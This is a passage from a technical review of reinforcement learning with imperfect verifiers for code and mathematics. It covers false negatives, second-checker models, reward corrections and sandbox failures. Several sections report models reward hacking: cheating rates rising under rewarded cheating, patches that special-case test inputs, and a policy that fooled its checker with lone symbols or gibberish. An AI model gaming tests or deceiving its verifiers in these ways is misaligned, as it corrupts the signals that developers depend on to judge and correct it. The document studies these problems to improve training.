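There is good experimental evidence that rewarding cheating makes it more common. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, although those tasks were not in its training, but rose only slightly on the SWE-bench part. Models first trained to follow rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat. The cause in this experiment was false positives,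 meaning rewards for wrong behaviour.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a similar effect. When the Qwen Team trained a model without monitoring, its pass rate could stay high while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. When the team penalized these shortcuts during training, 0.56% of attempts passed using one, compared with 28.57% without the penalty, averaged over three benchmarks.

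Tests that are too loose can also let special-casing into training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches that had been included in the fine-tuning data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent, because they passed their tests. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, a language model judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these made an exception for the exact value that a test checks, and another checked for the test's random inputs and returned stored answers. Rajan makes no claim about how these patches affected the trained model.

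Zhang and colleagues ran the closest experiment on false negatives, comparing training on original tasks with training on audited ones. The model did receive rewards from faulty tests in those runs, but the team measured how many new tasks the trained models solved, not how often they special-cased tests or added things nobody had asked for.

The results still provide weak evidence. SWE-bench Verified, one of the two evaluation benchmarks, also contains many over-specified tests. If training on the original set had taught the model to anticipate unstated details in general, it should have had an advantage on those tests. That model scored lower than the one trained on audited tasks, so any such advantage was too small to make up for the other differences.

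No published study appears to have varied over-specified tests during training and then measured special-casing on clean tasks. A suitable experiment could start with tasks whose tests accept a wide range of correct programs and train the same model on several versions of them:

- the original tests;
- tests that also require one unstated detail;
- tests with a wrong expected output, which no correct program can pass;
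- tests that are too loose, to separate the effect of false positives.

Each version would need runs with visible tests and runs with hidden tests, because the policy can fit its code to the tests' inputs much more easily when it can see them. The researchers would then give every trained model new tasks with clear statements and accurate tests, and count special-casing and unrequested changes separately. They would need a large evaluation set, because detecting a rise in special-casing from 3% to 6% with 80% power takes about 750 independent attempts per condition. The LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench has only 103 problems in each version.

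## Rechecking rejected programs and correcting the update

Repairing a test or a task statement removes a false negative before training begins, but each task needs its own repair. Alternating with a trusted verifier is possible only when one is available. Other methods keep the tests as they are and handle their wrong verdicts during training. Some use a second checker to recheck rejected answers, and others adjust the update to account for a known error rate. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics.

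### A small model that rechecks rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) first counted how often a rule-based checker rejects correct mathematics answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. They kept the 226,000 answers that the checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected even though they were in the required box. Two larger language models then compared these answers with the answer key, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake.

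The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false-negative rate. If the checker was right to accept all of the roughly 775,000 other answers, its false-negative rate was about 10%. This rate would be higher if some of those answers were wrong or had no box.

False negatives were more common in training on 5,000 harder problems, where they made up about 20% of rollouts. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every answer in the group for about 50% of the problems, while the larger models did so for only 35%. The policy therefore got no gradient from about 15% of the problems even though it had solved them at least once.

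The larger models required too much compute to use throughout training, so Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, TinyV, to do the same job. TinyV reads the question, the answer key and the policy's answer, then outputs "True" or "False" without any reasoning. It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, so it can overturn rejections but not acceptances. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with and without TinyV.

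| Training run | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

TinyV raised the average scores by 2.6 and 2.8 points and added 6% overhead to training. Much of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Without that benchmark, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The researchers also chose training problems that had produced false negatives, so the benefit on an ordinary set of problems would probably be smaller.

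### When a second check helps most

The value of a second check depends on how many of the rejected programs are correct, which changes as the policy improves. Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct programs at random and accept no wrong ones. A second checker then reviews the rejected programs and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The last two rows of the table use the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong programs in large groups.

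| Per 100 programs | Policy 30% accurate | Policy 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected but correct | 6 | 18 |
| Rejected and wrong | 70 | 10 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 8% | 64% |
| Correct programs restored | 5.4 | 16.2 |
| Wrong programs admitted | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage gap without the second check, as share of clean | 86% | 53% |
| Advantage gap with the second check, as share of clean | 91% | 88% |

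The second check raises the Youden index from 0.8 to 0.93 in both cases, but it helps the stronger policy far more. It also takes less work for that policy, because it covers 28 programs instead of 76.

On a task that the policy solves only 5% of the time, the second check would restore 0.9 correct programs per 100 and admit 4.75 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted programs would be wrong. In large groups, the advantage gap would fall from 89% to 69% of its clean value. In groups of eight, the expected update would still rise slightly, from 81% to 88% of its clean value, because more groups would have mixed rewards. A developer could avoid most of the risk by using the second check only on tasks that the policy already solves fairly often, but the check would then not restore the rare correct programs that tests reject on harder tasks.

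The calculation also assumes that the second checker makes its mistakes at random. If it always accepts the same kind of wrong program, the policy can learn to write that kind.

### How a policy learned to fool the second checker

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this problem in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first tested three rule-based checkers. When the checkers accepted an answer from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. The checkers rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones.

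Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to recheck rejected answers. The policy's best average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. This checker was much weaker than the one in the calculation above. In a separate test on problems from the same dataset, it recovered only half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, and 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

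Fine-tuning the second checker made it more accurate. Averaged over four datasets, it recovered 62% of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Yet the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while the oracle reward, which GPT-4o supplied, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the checker accepted both.

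Limiting the second check to rejections does not prevent this, because the rules reject a lone "{" and so send it to the model, which accepts it.

The original checker had a similar weakness, accepting about 24% of wrong answers made of empty symbols, but the policy never exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify, a checker that gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning first. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of the wrong answers in each of six kinds of attack, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward. TinyV also gives its verdict directly, which may make it harder to fool, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unknown.

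### Why code is harder to recheck

TinyV only has to check whether two short answers mean the same thing. Code has no short answer to compare, so a second checker has to read the whole program, run it, or assess whether the assertion the program failed was fair.

A model that reads the program has to find bugs that tests would normally find. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, on solutions to programming problems, after deliberately breaking half of the solutions. It accepted 53% of the broken programs and rejected 23% of the correct ones. As a second checker in the calculation above, with a policy whose accuracy is 30%, it would restore 4.6 correct programs per 100 and admit 37 wrong ones. The Youden index would fall from 0.8 to 0.42, so training would work better without it. A stronger model would make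 fewer mistakes, but it would need more compute per program, and the policy could learn to add comments that persuade it to accept wrong programs.

Rechecking a rejected program by running it again requires something to compare its output with. For a contest problem, the second checker can run several human solutions on new inputs and see whether their outputs match the program's. This catches false negatives caused by a wrong expected output, but not those that occur because a problem has several valid answers, unless someone also writes a program to judge the output. A repository task usually has only one known fix, so a model would have to write new tests for the second checker.

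*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could write a test for a SWE-bench Verified issue that failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model did so on 22.2% of the tasks before training and 62.2% after, while GPT-5.6-sol reached 87.8%. The study also found that poor tests could make fixes worse. When the Qwen model revised its fixes using tests from another copy of itself, the share of issues it resolved fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, whereas using tests from GPT-5.6-sol raised the share to 65.3%.

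Judging the failed assertion looks like the most practical choice for over-specified tests. In the first section's example, the checker would see that the task doesn't specify an order but the test requires [3, 2], and conclude that [2, 3] should also pass. It wouldn't need to read the program, so comments in the code couldn't influence it. It could also reuse its verdict for every later rollout that failed the same assertion.

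A program that fails a bad assertion may still be wrong, so it has to pass everything else. Many test frameworks stop a test at its first failed assertion, so the checker would have to remove the bad one and rerun the test. When Zhang and colleagues did this after training, 30% of the rejected programs passed. The two models in their audit also disagreed about some assertions, and a training system would have to settle such cases without a human.

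No published study appears to have trained a model on code using a second check only for rejected programs. Xu and colleagues name software engineering as future work.

### Correcting rewards for a known error rate

A second check tries to find out which rejections were wrong. If only the error rates are known, the algorithm can instead change the rewards so that they are right on average. Let r* be the reward an error-free verifier would give and r̃ the reward the faulty verifier gives. If errors are random, a wrong program earns δ_FP on average and a correct one earns 1 − δ_FN, so

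$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \delta_{FP} + J\,r^*$$

Solving for r* gives the corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \delta_{FP}}{J}$$

With 20% false negatives and 10% false positives, J is 0.7. An accepted program gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, about −0.14. A correct program's reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong program's averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with an accurate verifier.

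In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of adjustment a backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt it from earlier work on training classifiers with mislabelled examples.

The correction does nothing if GRPO then normalizes the rewards in the usual way. Subtracting δ_FP moves every reward in the group by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean undoes that. Dividing by J stretches the rewards and their standard deviation equally, so the division cancels too:

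$$\frac{\hat r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\hat r)}{\operatorname{std}(\hat r)} = \frac{(\tilde r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\tilde r))/J}{\operatorname{std}(\tilde r)/J} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\tilde r)}{\operatorname{std}(\tilde r)}$$

This holds whenever J is positive. If J is negative, wrong programs pass more often than correct ones, so the correction rightly reverses the sign of every advantage.

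### Two ways to keep the correction

One solution is to use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. El Mansouri and colleagues use a single pair of error rates for a whole dataset, so their correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This is mathematically the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the strength of the KL penalty by J.

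The smaller KL penalty matters because, as shown earlier, training with a KL penalty settles at a lower accuracy when there are false negatives. But a developer could get the same effect by tuning the learning rate and the penalty, without knowing the error rates. In one experiment with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.8% to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training with accurate rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler explanation may be that the original learning rate and penalty were not the best for this model.

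The other solution keeps GRPO's division but replaces the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would have been without errors. The estimate is the square root of

$$Z = \operatorname{Var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\delta_{FN}(1-\delta_{FN}) + (1-\bar r)\,\delta_{FP}(1-\delta_{FP})}{J^2}$$

where r̄ is the group's average corrected reward. The second term is the extra variance due to the wrong verdicts.

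For a policy that is 90% accurate and tests with 20% false negatives, the variance of the corrected rewards in a large group is 0.315. Subtracting the extra variance of 0.225 leaves 0.09, the variance of accurate rewards. Correct programs then have an average advantage of +0.33 and wrong ones −3, so the gap between them is 3.33, as it would be with accurate rewards.

The correction restores the average update by giving each verdict more weight. In this example, it changes a rejected program's advantage from about −1.6 to −3, even when the program is correct and the tests rejected it by mistake. These mistakes balance out over many updates, but each one distorts its own update more than it would without the correction.

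With small groups, Z can also be negative, in which case it has no real square root. In this example, Z is about −0.08 if seven of eight programs pass. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number, which then determines how large the update is.

### A correction that needs only the false-negative rate

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It gives each program a weight, chosen so that the average update points in the right direction. One way to derive such weights is to require that a correct program's weight averages zero. An accepted program then gets δ_FN and a rejected one gets −(1 − δ_FN):

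$$(1-\delta_{FN})\,\delta_{FN} - \delta_{FN}(1-\delta_{FN}) = 0$$

The average weight of a wrong program is −J. With 20% false negatives and no false positives, accepted programs get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. The weights of correct programs therefore average to zero, while every wrong program gets −0.8. Because the probabilities add up to one, making wrong programs less likely makes correct ones more likely. The average update has the same direction as with an accurate verifier and is J times as large.

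The backward correction divides by J, so when J is 0.1, it puts the rewards for accepted and rejected programs 10 points apart, and a single wrong verdict can dominate an update. The forward correction does not divide by J, and its weights for accepted and rejected programs always differ by exactly 1.

The forward weights are the original reward minus a constant, so group normalization would cancel their effect as well. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections after normalization.

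Both formulas depend only on whether the tests accepted the program, so no value of δ_FN can distinguish a correct program that the tests always reject from an incorrect one.

### Estimating the error rates

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model rechecks about 10% of them. Suppose the tests accept 240 of 1,000 programs, all of them correct, and the model finds that 6 of 76 rechecked programs are correct. Then probably about 60 of the 760 rejected programs are correct, so the estimated false-negative rate is 60/300, or 20%. If the model recognized only 3 of those 6 correct programs, the estimate would be about 11%.

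This takes less compute than rechecking every rejected program, and a mistake by the small model changes only the estimated rate, not the reward of a particular program. The small model would still need some way to recognize correct code, so all the difficulties of rechecking programs still apply.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the verifier's error rates before training. They set aside 20% of the dataset, spoil half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and count its errors. On GSM8K, this gives 747 correct and 747 spoiled answers, enough to estimate J to within about 18% to 24% for the two reward models they tested.

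This method would fail for most test suites because the correct programs in the sample would be the reference solutions, which almost always pass. The estimated false-negative rate would be close to zero even if the tests rejected many other correct programs. A useful estimate would need correct programs from the policy itself and would have to be updated as the policy changed.

### How much the corrections helped

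Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards when they corrected for the errors of real verifiers in mathematics. The gain was 10.8 points when they corrected for the injected, format-dependent false negatives described earlier.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their method with reward models as verifiers. The table shows the accuracy of the trained policies.

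| Task | False positives | False negatives | Policy and algorithm | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 64.0% | 68.5% |
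| GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| APPS (code) | 53.0% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS (code) | 53.0% | 23.3% | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, but another result in the paper suggests that differences of two or three points may be partly due to chance. For the two GRPO comparisons on GSM8K, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried correcting the rewards but then dividing by their ordinary standard deviation. By their own algebra, as shown above, this should leave every advantage unchanged. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The 3.7-point drop is more likely a sign of how much two equivalent runs can differ, although El Mansouri and colleagues take the results as confirmation that the standard deviation needs adjusting too.

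The code results provide little evidence about false negatives from tests. In those runs, the reward model replaced the tests and accepted more than half of the broken programs, so the correction mostly had to handle false positives.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

The corrections assume that errors are random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests what happens when they are not. The paper uses an existing set of mathematics problems whose answer keys are supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About 16% of these answers were correct, and the paper removes them, leaving 12,769 problems.

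Cai and colleagues' forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO when half of the training problems had wrong answer keys, even though it was given the true error rates. Neither it nor any of four other modified algorithms gained more than two points on every benchmark. All of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys.

The algebra above suggests why. On a problem with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so the false-negative rate is 100%. It also accepts the wrong answer in the key, which the model is fairly likely to give. J is therefore negative on these problems and close to 1 on the others. A single correction for the whole dataset scales all updates by the same positive number, so the updates from problems with wrong keys remain misleading. Fixing those updates would require knowing which problems have wrong keys, and a developer who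 knew that could remove the problems instead.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* raises a related objection. Many corrections for mislabelled data in classification use a table of how often each category is mistaken for another. Such a table can't be estimated for open-ended answers because they have no fixed list of categories. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by using only two categories, accepted and rejected, but that discards the information about which answers the verifier gets wrong.

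The forward correction also failed on a coding task with natural errors. In Text2SQL, a model turns a question into a SQL database query, and the verifier compares the query's results with those of a reference query. *Noisy Data is Destructive* reports a manual check that found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 training examples (62%) from the BIRD dataset. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model did significantly worse than with ordinary GRPO.

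A wrong reference query, like a wrong answer key, produces both false positives and false negatives. As with over-specified tests, these errors are hard to correct for because the same task produces the same wrong verdict every time.

### Leaving out rollouts whose execution failed

The training system can sometimes detect an unreliable verdict without checking the program. If the sandbox crashes or a test environment fails to start, the run provides no evidence about whether the program was correct, but a reward of 0 would still treat it as rejected.

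Tao and colleagues avoid this when they train the model that writes tests. They score each test by running it on the original code, the reference fix and up to eight other attempted fixes. If any run on an attempted fix breaks down for operational reasons, they give the whole rollout an advantage of zero and leave it out of the group's mean and standard deviation. When they train the model that repairs code, they also give an advantage of zero to any rollout whose final test run breaks down.

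The system needs to leave the rollout out of the group's statistics as well as set its advantage to zero. In the earlier group with four correct programs out of eight, suppose that a sandbox failure caused the two false rejections. If the system leaves those two programs out, the two accepted programs get an advantage of +1.41 and the four wrong ones get −0.71. If it only set the two advantages to zero, the update would not penalize those programs, but their false zero rewards would still lower the group's mean and change the advantages of the other six.

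Leaving out programs on which the sandbox fails helps most when the policy is strong. If all eight programs are correct and the sandbox fails on one, leaving that one out correctly produces no update, whereas counting it as a rejection applies the large penalty calculated earlier.

The system has to distinguish a broken sandbox from a broken program. A program that uses up all the memory can crash the sandbox, and it should get a reward of 0. If the system never penalized such programs, training would make other wrong programs less likely but not these, and the policy might learn to write more of them. Running the program again in a fresh sandbox would help, since a real fault in the program should cause the same failure twice.

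Tao and colleagues don't separately measure how much this handling of failed runs improved their models. They do compare a repair model trained with generated tests to one trained with tests from the benchmark. The first resolved 70.9% of SWE-bench Verified issues and the second 72.6%. Under their reward rule, a correct fix that failed the generated test earned 0.1 instead of at least 1.0, so false negatives may explain part of the difference. Generated tests that were too loose could also explain it.

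### Which methods researchers have tried on code

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecking rejections | Gains of about 2 to 3 points, but one policy learned to fool the checker | No published training run |
| Backward correction | Gains with injected errors and with reward models | Gains of 0.1 and 1.5 points on APPS, with a reward model instead of tests |
| Forward correction | Gains with rule-based checkers, none with wrong answer keys | No consistent gain on SQL with wrong reference queries |
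| Leaving out failed executions | Not applicable to answer matching | Part of Tao and colleagues' training, with no separate measurement |

Only the SQL experiment used a real coding verifier known to reject correct programs, and the correction did not help there. Leaving out failed executions has the least direct evidence but needs the fewest assumptions, because it requires neither an error-rate estimate nor a judgement about whether the program is correct. Leaving them out cannot help with an over-specified test, which runs normally but returns the wrong verdict.
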